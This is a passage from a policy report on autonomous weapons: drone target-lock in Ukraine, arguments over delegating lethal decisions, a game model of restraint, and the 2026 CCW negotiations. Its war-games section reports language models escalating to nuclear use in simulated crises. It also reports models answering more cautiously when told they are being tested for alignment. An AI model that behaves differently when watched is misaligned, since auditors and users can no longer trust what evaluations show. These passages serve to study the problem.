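A person and a machine together would be safer than the machine alone, though they would reject more lawful targets and take longer. When there is no time for a person to decide, as when a ship defends itself against missiles, the targets are usually objects, to which the dignity objection does not apply.

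Heyns was also concerned that machines would lack the mercy soldiers sometimes show beyond what the law requires. A sniper might decide not to shoot an enemy conscript washing in a river, although the law would allow it. A machine that never made a mistake could still kill him. Heyns acknowledged that soldiers are also capable of depravity, and a machine might prevent some murders that people commit out of hatred or fear. A test of accuracy would rightly count those murders against the soldiers, but it would also count the spared conscript as a missed target.

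## The case for delegation from speed, accuracy and rivalry

Supporters of delegation point to attacks that happen too fast for any human decision, unlike the case of Heyns's sniper, who has time to decide whether to spare the conscript. They also argue that machines could obey the law better than frightened soldiers do, and that a force that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not.

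### Speed

The speed argument for delegation is strongest in defence against incoming missiles. If a warship's radar picks up a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, it will arrive in about 67 seconds. That is long enough for an officer to look at the track and approve an interceptor. If eight missiles arrive together, she has about eight seconds for each, and less once the interceptors' flight time is subtracted. A rule that she must approve every shot could get the crew killed while she works through the list.

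The Pentagon may extend this kind of defence. In January 2026 it announced Swarm Forge, a project to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Breaking Defense suggested that these might include coordinating defences against missiles and drone swarms at superhuman speed.

The argument from speed applies only partly to fights between drones. An interceptor closing on another drone has to correct its course many times a second, faster than a person watching delayed video can react. That is a good reason to automate the steering, but a person could still choose the target. An attack drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 200 seconds to cross ten kilometres, which is enough time for a person to approve one interception. A swarm of 100 leaves two seconds for each drone, which is too little for a person to approve them one by one. Mistakes also do less harm, as long as the interceptors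 attack only objects too small to carry a person.

The premise that there is no time for human review is false for buildings that planners have studied for days. The site at Minab had been in American files for years, and the staff had to hurry because their commanders wanted to hit 1,000 targets at once. A sudden, massive attack may stop the enemy from moving missiles out of depots, but staff can check fixed targets before a war starts, and a force that wants to strike more of them can train more reviewers. Even if a building matters only because an enemy general will be inside for the next 20 minutes, an officer can approve the strike in time if the staff already know the building. The speed of future warfare, which the doctrine cites, is therefore a much better argument for automatic defence than for automatic bombing.

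### Drones that lose their operators

Jamming in Ukraine provides a different reason to delegate. The operator may have time to decide, but her decision cannot reach the drone.

Many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock. A person marks the target for the drone's camera, and the software keeps steering towards it if the link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described it in a Business Insider interview relayed by UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. He said operators often lose the signal before impact. Jamming can cause this, as can a steep dive that breaks the drone's connection to its Starlink satellite. He added that all the systems now in the field still largely have a human in the loop. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but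 Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard called the present stage "task-level autonomy", meaning autonomy in tracking, navigation and the final approach.

An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a drone that an operator guides to the right area, where it searches for and identifies the target on its own. If such a drone can select a target its operator has never seen, it is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. The expert also warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly forces.

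Ukraine makes a similar claim about Operation Spider's Web, its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases with drones smuggled close to them in trucks. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes and set off their warheads automatically when they detected a target. It also said the attack hit 41 aircraft. If its account of the drones is accurate, those drones had considerable autonomy, but within tight limits, because people had chosen the bases and most large objects on a bomber base are military.

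Litnarovych (2026) reports in *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, described a Russian Molniya drone that had hit a Ukrainian facility. The drone reportedly carried only a camera and a computer, without the usual control antenna. If that is right, nobody could have steered it by the usual link or called it back. But a person could have loaded an image of the facility before launch, so the missing antenna is not evidence of who chose the target.

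The best-documented cases are drones that finish an attack a person has started, and jamming is a strong argument for delegation there. It is a weaker argument for letting a drone look for a new target after losing its link, because the force could program it to crash or fly home instead. That would waste a drone and might spare an enemy gun, and such losses add up in a war that uses thousands of drones a month. Breaking Defense reported in 2025 that only about 0.5% of the drones Ukraine bought had AI guidance. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted at least half of that year's purchases to have it, which would mean about a million drones.

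### Accuracy

AI guidance makes drones hit their targets more often. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. Kirichenko (2025) gives a rise from 30–50% to around 80%, which is an improvement of only 1.6 to 2.7 times, so the size of the gain depends on a disputed baseline. These figures measure whether a drone hits the target its operator chose, so a strike on a wrongly chosen target, such as an ambulance, would still count as a success.

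Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than human soldiers. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has identified a threat, even at the risk of being destroyed. It also would not act out of revenge for dead comrades. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each use of force against the law and the rules of engagement and block any that broke them. He did not claim that the technology was ready, and he later supported a moratorium until it was.

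For Arkin's argument to hold, a machine only has to break the law less often than soldiers do. But infantry are not always the right comparison. Like an autonomous weapon, a drone operator 20 kilometres behind the front does not have to shoot first to survive, so remote control already provides much of the benefit while the link works. Fear and anger also explain only some civilian deaths. No published account blames them for the deaths at Minab, where a machine without emotions would have used the same wrong label from the same database.

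Testing the claim would require putting the same situations to the weapon and to trained soldiers. Testers would count how often each attacked someone the law protects, and how often each failed to attack a lawful target, since a weapon that never fires commits no crimes. The trials would need smoke, bad light, wounded and surrendering soldiers, and opponents trying to fool the weapon. They would also need to be numerous. Even if the weapon made no unlawful attack in testing, it would take about 3,000 independent decisions to be 95% confident that its true rate was below one in 1,000, because

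0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

No published trial of this kind seems to exist. The available evidence is mixed and mostly concerns object recognition. Maven's older results fell by half or more in bad weather. In Ukraine, CSIS found that software had extended the range of target recognition from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and that it could recognise some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. But the models need constant new data from the front because the enemy keeps changing its methods.

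A new trick can also defeat a machine that handles familiar ones well. Paul Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) that American engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching marines, then invited eight marines to sneak up on it. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. A human sentry would probably have noticed the two under the box, who were giggling.

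Frequent updates make good evidence harder to gather. The Department of War's AI strategy (2026) aims to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This goal applies to general AI models, not specifically to drone software. But a new model may fail where the old one succeeded, and 30 days is very little time for thousands of realistic trials.

### Rivalry as a game

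Defense Secretary Hegseth, who signed that strategy, called military AI a race in which "speed wins". He told the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. The strongest version of this rivalry argument is that if an enemy gains a decisive advantage by delegating, a state that refuses to delegate may lose the war and leave its own civilians under occupation.

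A simple game shows when the argument works. States A and B each choose either to require human approval for strikes or to delegate. The payoffs below are invented. A's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

| | B requires approval | B delegates |
|---|---:|---:|
| A requires approval | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B requires approval, A gets a payoff of four by delegating and three by also requiring approval. If B delegates, A gets one by delegating and zero by requiring approval. A therefore does better by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both delegate and get one each, when they could have had three each by requiring approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

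Mutual restraint becomes stable if delegating alone is less attractive. Suppose the side that delegates alone gets two instead of four, because its machines kill friendly troops and drive away allies. Neither side then gains by abandoning restraint on its own, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. If *p* is the probability that B will require approval, A expects 3*p* from restraint and *p* + 1 from delegation. A should hold back only if *p* is above one half, so two governments that would both prefer restraint can still delegate because they mistrust each other.

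Even with the original payoffs, restraint can last if the states face the same choice every year and each would respond to cheating by delegating permanently. A cheat gains one extra point a year until the other side responds, then loses two points a year compared with continued restraint. If each year counts *w* times as much as the year before, and the response takes *k* years, cheating does not pay as long as

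*w*ᵏ ≥ 1/3

With *w* at 0.8, restraint survives a delay of four years but not five. A government fighting for its survival may care much less about later years. If *w* falls to 0.3, even a response after one year is too slow to deter it. (Whether a rival could detect the change at all is a question for a later section.)

The benefits and risks of delegation also depend on what a state delegates. Target lock gives a large advantage under jamming with modest drawbacks, so it is unsurprising that both sides in Ukraine have pursued this kind of autonomy. For buildings studied in advance, delegation saves little useful time and removes a check on mistakes. Requiring human approval may then be the better choice whatever the enemy does, because an enemy's bombing of warehouses without approval is not a good reason to do the same. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed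 states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use them, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Those are only declarations, but they show that governments do not treat every kind of delegation as something a rival can force on them.

### What the rivals are doing

Hegseth's strategy names neither China nor Russia, though it has a classified annex. In its 2019 defence white paper, China said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. Chinese diplomats have supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but they define them so narrowly that the ban would cover few real ones. Russia accepts human control in principle but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Neither government seems to have published a review procedure like the one in Directive 3000.09. The Molniya drone and the attack on the petrol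 station in Zaporizhzhia suggest that Russia lets software finish some attacks, but they do not show that Russia, let alone China, has stopped requiring people to approve planned strikes.

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would join 11 existing combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). It would spread autonomous systems through the armed forces and adapt them faster than the present purchasing system can. The Pentagon wants to triple spending on autonomous warfare and has requested $74 billion for drones and counter-drone technology, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026).

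The command still needs legal authority. The National Law Review explains that the president can create it himself and notify Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and some of its budget and purchasing powers may require legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with more limited purchasing powers. Vincent reported that the officials preparing the Pentagon's version wrote in the November memo that, without new legislation, Hegseth could delegate existing authorities. The Army has meanwhile ordered faster fielding of several autonomous systems, including artillery and missile systems, by the 2028 fiscal year.

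The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build affordable unmanned systems in quantity and to focus on "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission does not change who must approve a strike, but a rival's planners may see a four-star command for autonomous warfare and conclude that the United States is less likely to hold back. In the version of the game where restraint depends on trust, that conclusion could be enough to make them delegate.

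The command could also affect the evidence on accuracy. The project preparing it will use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to decide which systems to expand, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Combat would supply some of the realistic evidence that Arkin's claim lacks, but early mistakes would harm people near the targets.

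### Escalation before leaders can act

The main counterargument is that if both sides delegate for speed, their systems could turn a minor clash into a war before any leader can intervene. In a hypothetical case, two armies face each other across a border, each with drones that answer any attack ten seconds later with twice as many strikes. One drone fires by mistake. After a minute the two sides have made 127 strikes, and their ministers are still trying to reach each other to explain the accident. If a person had to approve each response, the mistaken strike might have been the only one.

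No government is known to have such a reckless policy, and the danger in the example comes from automatic retaliation. Automatic interception is much safer, because shooting down eight missiles destroys nothing on the enemy's territory. A force could let machines intercept missiles and still require a person to approve any strike in return. This would keep delegation where the speed argument is strongest and remove most of the risk in the border example.

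*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. It cites the argument that, in the Cuban missile crisis, an AI programmed to assume everyone acts rationally might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges AI "somewhat likely" to raise the chance of a great-power war through proxy wars, in which large powers back opposing sides. It leaves three objections open: large powers can deny their part in a proxy war, which may slow escalation; leaders did de-escalate under great pressure in the Cold War; and AI could improve early warning and crisis management. These are informed judgements about events that have never happened, so they cannot establish the size of the risk.

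### War games with language models

Researchers have studied a related risk by having language models play leaders in simulated crises. These games are more relevant to the advice a commander or minister might receive than to drones, because the models differ from the software that guides a drone and the games do not measure the effects of machine speed.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues gave five AI models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, control of imaginary nations. All five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. In another 2024 experiment, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

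Newer models have not removed the concern. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. None chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

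GPT-5.2 rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in open-ended games but did so in every game with a deadline. Payne's simulation also occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, without telling the opponent that this was an accident. These replacements caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, after GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions. This gives some support to the worry about accidents under time pressure. But 21 games is a small sample, and the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

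Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios on nuclear policy, varying the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. These figures are not directly comparable with Payne's, because Payne counted whole games in which a model was trying to beat an opponent and had many chances to escalate, while Jensen and colleagues counted single multiple-choice answers. The same model may therefore look cautious or reckless depending on the exercise.

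Models can also give different answers when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A minister who consulted such a model once would not know whether asking again would produce the opposite advice. Neither study compared the models with human players, so neither shows that the models are more dangerous than people.

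The most recent results suggest that a safety test could be misleading if the model is told about it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The average was about 21. When he added one sentence telling them that they were being tested for alignment with human values, it fell to seven, and every model's average dropped. The added sentence also reduced the number of models for which the probability of success was the most influential factor from 17 to eight, with civilian deaths mattering most for the other 12.

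Chupilkin tested only one very direct sentence, and he does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. He recommends that auditors compare results with and without obvious signs of a test. A military planning tool would not normally include such a sentence, so its users might get the less restrained answers.

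## The attempt to write a treaty

Two governments that both prefer to keep human approval may still give it up because neither trusts the other to keep it. A treaty could reduce that mistrust if it set a clear rule and gave each side some reason to expect the other to follow it. Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument, but they did not agree on whether it would be legally binding.

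### How one government can stop the rest

The CCW dates from 1980 and deals with conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The convention is a framework. The rules on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that consent to it. The 128 parties take decisions by consensus, so a proposal passes only if none of them objects.

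Consensus has an advantage, which is that a rule that survives it may have the main military powers behind it. In 1995 the parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, and the United States and Russia both joined that protocol later. The record since then is poor. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, cites The Guardian's finding that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (A protocol of 2003 deals with clearing unexploded munitions, not with which weapons a force may use.)

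The talks on autonomous weapons began with informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all the parties, then took over but made slow progress. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* reports that 88 states met for a week in August 2018 and finished at 1.15 a.m. on the sixth day, when their only recommendation was to keep exploring options. Governments' proposals ranged from a binding treaty to no new measures at all. In 2023 the parties gave the group the narrower job of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group held 30 days of formal meetings on this over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft, called the rolling text,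 as the talks went on.

### What the experts agreed in September

The GGE adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. The chair stopped the clock that evening, and the delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th.

The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system by its ability to identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Shortly before the report's adoption, the chair said the group understood this paragraph to apply regardless of a system's intended purpose or main function, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or function but did not adopt them. A drone that can choose its own targets would therefore count even if its makers intended that mode only for emergencies.

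He also explained that a "specific group of targets" in the text means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system works out which objects to strike, the weapon is autonomous. This is very close to the definition in the American directive of 2023, so the munition that searches a valley for one model of rocket launcher would be autonomous under both. Russia, the United States and China have all allowed the text's definition to go forward, which is an achievement after 12 years of talks, though the paragraph leaves governments free to revise it.

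The prohibitions are less ambitious. According to the ICRC, the draft of July 2026 prohibited using these weapons when nobody could anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law of war requires. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that the adopted report keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply with that law. But the law already prohibited such attacks. Turkey made this explicit on the last day by putting on record that it reads the word "must" throughout the text as referring only to obligations a state already has.

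The report also affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. In den Bosch later told delegates that the report specifies how people exercise that control and judgement, according to another automatic transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life and others on responsibility and accountability. The risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. In Turkey's reading, a weapon may still perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier. Under that reading, a commander could set an area and a time limit, stop watching, and still comply.

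Governments had been arguing over this language for years. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes how Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in 2025. Russia called it subjective. The United States objected that the term was new, that existing law did not require it, and that governments already disagreed about what such terms meant.

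The text lost several provisions at the end. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post account of the final day, based on documents and three people familiar with the discussions. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the draft with the UN's cameras off and campaigners out of the room. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations.

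| Subject | Before the final cuts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and judgement | Required | Required |
| Human review of targets that AI has identified | Required before an attack | Removed |
| Predictability and reliability | Required | No reference |
| Explainability and traceability | Required | No reference |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Removed |
| Design and development | Covered | No reference |
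| Body of law | All international law | The law of war only |

Human Rights Watch independently lists all of these cuts except the removal of the human review clause, which only the Post reports. That clause attracted the most attention, but its removal is also the easiest to understand. If it required a person to review each target before the weapon strikes, it would have banned most of the weapons the text was supposed to regulate, because a weapon that waits for such a review is not autonomous. It would have added little to the rest of the text if it only required a person to review the types of target beforehand.

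The loss of predictability and reliability probably matters more. Engineers can test both, and the ICRC had named them among the elements that governments must keep. Some of the duty is still implied, since a commander cannot anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. But it has shifted from the weapon's designers, who are the ones who could fix the problem, to the commander who uses it. The change to the body of law also matters in practice, because human rights law governs policing. A text confined to the law of war offers no protection to a crowd if a police force uses the same drone against it.

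### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricts the rest. It supported the July draft as a basis for negotiation but warned that, without additions, the text would only restate existing law. It proposed wording for two of these additions in its August working paper.

The first is the ban, mentioned earlier, on weapons triggered by a person's presence. It would also cover any other weapon whose target profile (the set of characteristics its sensors look for) represents people. It would apply "in all circumstances", to development as well as use. Besides the danger to surrendering or wounded soldiers, the ICRC cites two risks beyond the battlefield. Police and security forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law permits them to use force only as a last resort, and armed groups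 and criminals might acquire or modify them.

The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. The chair's earlier drafts, including the December 2025 version, contained this rule, but the July draft did not.

The two additions support each other. If infantry attacked on motorcycles, for example, a manufacturer might sell a munition designed to target motorcycles. It could argue that the first rule does not apply because the target profile represents a vehicle rather than its rider. The second rule would still prohibit the munition, because a motorcycle is not a military object by nature. The GGE's report contains neither rule, so it would allow a commander to use the munition if she could limit its effects as the law of war requires.

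The ICRC's proposed rule on targeting people is the easiest of its proposals to state precisely. Someone with access to the software could check whether its target profile represents a human being, though a later section considers whether outsiders could get that access. The ban on unpredictable weapons is much harder to apply, because nobody has proposed how unpredictable a weapon must be before it is banned. An army at war would also lose the most by following the rule on people. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone already looks for infantry as well as vehicles, and a government fighting for its survival would have to give up that capability while its enemy might not.

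### The Review Conference

The parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding instrument and finishing them within a year, according to Khaama Press, relaying Reuters.

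By September, 76 states had declared support for negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, about 55% of its membership. Reports from the conference put the number in favour of binding rules at about 100. But the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and any one of them could have blocked it.

Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately dragged out the discussions, while the American delegation looked for a statement that everybody could accept. Russian objections over procedure forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how well states were applying the existing protocols, which is the purpose of a review conference.

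Six other governments (Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey) preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of The Guardian's report. The summary lists China, Ukraine and Iran among the governments that supported a new protocol or were ready to. A protocol may not restrict China much, because China has defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly. Under consensus, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay silent if it expects another to object, so the list of public opponents probably understates the resistance.

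The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Texas Public Radio, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The GGE will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument and other possible measures on how to apply the law of war to these weapons. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews.

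Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and pointed out that a binding instrument is still possible. She has a point, because the previous mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument, and the new one is to write it. But Austria had warned in September that another mandate to deliberate would not settle the open issues. The parties have postponed the hardest of these, legal status, to a meeting at which any one of them can again refuse. Unless a government changes its mind before then, the most likely results are a non-binding text and a further extension.

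### The votes in New York

A majority in the UN General Assembly can pass a resolution over the objections of a few states. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the call for negotiations mentioned earlier, and 163 states supported it, according to an ICRC statement that Anews quoted.

That is almost the same number as in 2023, when the committee approved its first resolution on the subject by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, and China, Israel and Turkey were among those abstaining, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In December 2024 the full Assembly passed another resolution by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions, according to CIVICUS Lens. Support has hardly changed, but each resolution has gone further. The 2023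 resolution asked the Secretary-General for a report, the 2024 one set up consultations in New York, and the latest calls for negotiations.

These resolutions are not binding, so voting for one commits a government to little. The Assembly also has 193 members, compared with the CCW's 128. And governments that would reject a binding instrument can still support a call to negotiate "an instrument", which may explain part of the gap between 163 votes in New York and about 100 supporters of binding rules in Geneva.

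### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that the law of war already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". It also argues that these weapons could reduce the harm that war does. The American view, described earlier, is similar. Turkey goes further and says the GGE's work should not even be a step towards a binding instrument.

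This position has some merit. Using a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already unlawful in a city, and a commander who releases one there commits an offence. A ban written now might also cover a weapon that later proves safer for civilians than the artillery it would replace. Governments that break existing law may also break a new treaty on the same subject.

Austria answers that governments need legal clarity because without it they will develop "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The ICRC argues that existing law does not adequately address the problems these weapons raise, and that governments need specific prohibitions as well as a restatement of the old rules.

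The radar launcher example in an earlier section supports Austria's position. Two governments could examine the same launcher on the same two-day setting and reach opposite conclusions in good faith, because the law requires feasible precautions but does not limit how long a commander's judgement stays valid. Existing law also differs between states. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, told the GGE that agreeing to the text did not mean accepting its rules as settled customary law.

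So the case for new law is strong on questions the existing rules leave open, such as how far in advance a person may make the judgement and whether a machine may select people as targets. The case for a treaty that only repeats those rules is weak. If Turkey's reading of the September text prevails in 2028, the instrument will provide a common vocabulary but change very little about what armies may do, whether or not it is binding.

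### A treaty without the main military powers

Governments that want more could negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as they have done twice before. After the CCW agreed only modest limits on anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to ban them, and governments signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. In February 2007, Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, and governments adopted that treaty in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the November conference that states can agree a treaty in 15 months, which is about how long the cluster munitions process took.

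States could also avoid the need for consensus by negotiating a treaty through the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus, but its supporters took the text to the Assembly and passed it by a vote within days. Stop Killer Robots has named the Assembly as a possible forum for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty could also be broader than one negotiated in Geneva, because the 2025 consultations in New York covered human rights, ethics and security as well as the law of war.

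The weakness of such treaties is that major military powers can stay out of them. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the mine ban nor the cluster munition ban. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2023. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave the mine treaty. Their decision shows that members may abandon such a ban when they feel threatened by a neighbour that never accepted it.

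Supporters reply that a treaty can influence states that don't join it. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, paraphrases an ICRC disarmament adviser as arguing that the bans on mines and cluster munitions set a norm that even non-members hesitate to break. This is plausible for governments that care about their reputation or fight alongside members, but the norm did not stop the 2023 transfers of cluster munitions.

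The comparison with mines also makes a treaty on autonomous weapons look more promising than it is. A minefield leaves physical evidence, while autonomy can be a setting in software. The main powers could give up mines without changing how they fight, but the United States is creating a four-star command for autonomy. In the game from the previous section, a treaty between Austria and Mexico does not make Russia more likely to hold back. It would have most effect on suppliers and on members' own armed forces, and later governments could join it.

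The threat to leave has some value even if nobody carries it out. Russia told the September meeting that discussing these weapons in other forums would be "counterproductive", and it had complained in 2023 that the Assembly's resolution undermined the GGE. A government that can block everything in Geneva has reason to keep the talks there, and so some reason to let them produce a little. That may be part of why Russia accepted the November mandate. The treaty's supporters will have more bargaining power in 2028 if other governments believe these supporters are ready to leave.

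### Voluntary declarations

Governments have also made promises that are not legally binding. The United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan but not Russia or China. A separate series of international summits has produced its own declarations. About 60 states backed the one in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration, and the United States and China both declined.

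Such declarations are quick to write and can cover all military uses of AI, including those that would stall a treaty. They set no penalty for a government that breaks them, and the falling number of signatures suggests that governments have become less willing to make even this limited commitment. The United States has since reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met at the APEC summit. A rule agreed between their two countries would matter more than dozens of other signatures, but they have announced none.

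### Software that the talks leave out

Most of these proposals cover weapons but not decision-support systems. Conn and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that such software may not count as an autonomous weapon because people remain in charge of it, although its use could lead to many more civilian deaths. Lawmakers who focus on lethal autonomous weapons may therefore overlook it.

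Even if every element of the GGE's report and the ICRC's proposal had been binding law on 28 February 2026, neither would have applied to Maven or the Tomahawk missiles used at Minab. Maven recommended the school as a target but could not fire at it, and the missiles flew to a target that people had approved.

There are practical reasons for the omission. The CCW deals with weapons. Governments took 12 years to characterise an autonomous weapon, and they would need a long time to agree on which databases and ranking programs to include. Such programs also draw on secret intelligence, so armed forces would resist describing them.

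In 2025 the General Assembly voted by 167 to five to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on AI in the military domain as a whole, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Burundi and North Korea voted against.

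## Limits set by national law and by AI suppliers

Governments can limit what their own armed forces delegate to AI without a treaty. In 2026, several members of the US Congress proposed laws that would do this. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tried to set limits by contract, and the Pentagon responded by barring the company from its supply chain.

### Why a statute binds where a directive does not

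The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09, so it can rewrite the text or waive the senior review without a vote in Congress. A statute is harder to change or waive because only Congress can amend it, a presidential memorandum cannot override it, and officials may waive its requirements only if the text allows them to.

So far Congress has mostly asked for information. The Pentagon must report changes to the directive within 30 days and notify Congress of each waiver. Members who object can question officials, hold a hearing or refuse to fund the weapon, but a notice does not stop the weapon by itself. Congress also gets no notice when a programme office wrongly classes a munition as semi-autonomous, because the munition then skips the senior review without needing a waiver.

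A US statute would be hard to enforce in court. American judges are reluctant to review military operations, and the family of someone killed abroad would struggle to bring a case. A president might also claim that Congress cannot tell the commander-in-chief how to fight. Enforcement would therefore depend largely on Congress's control of money and its access to records. A statute that merely repeats a vague standard would also make that standard harder to remove without making it clearer.

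### Bans, approvals and records

Three Democratic senators each introduced a bill between March and June 2026, according to MeriTalk's summary. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to authorise a nuclear launch and bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation.

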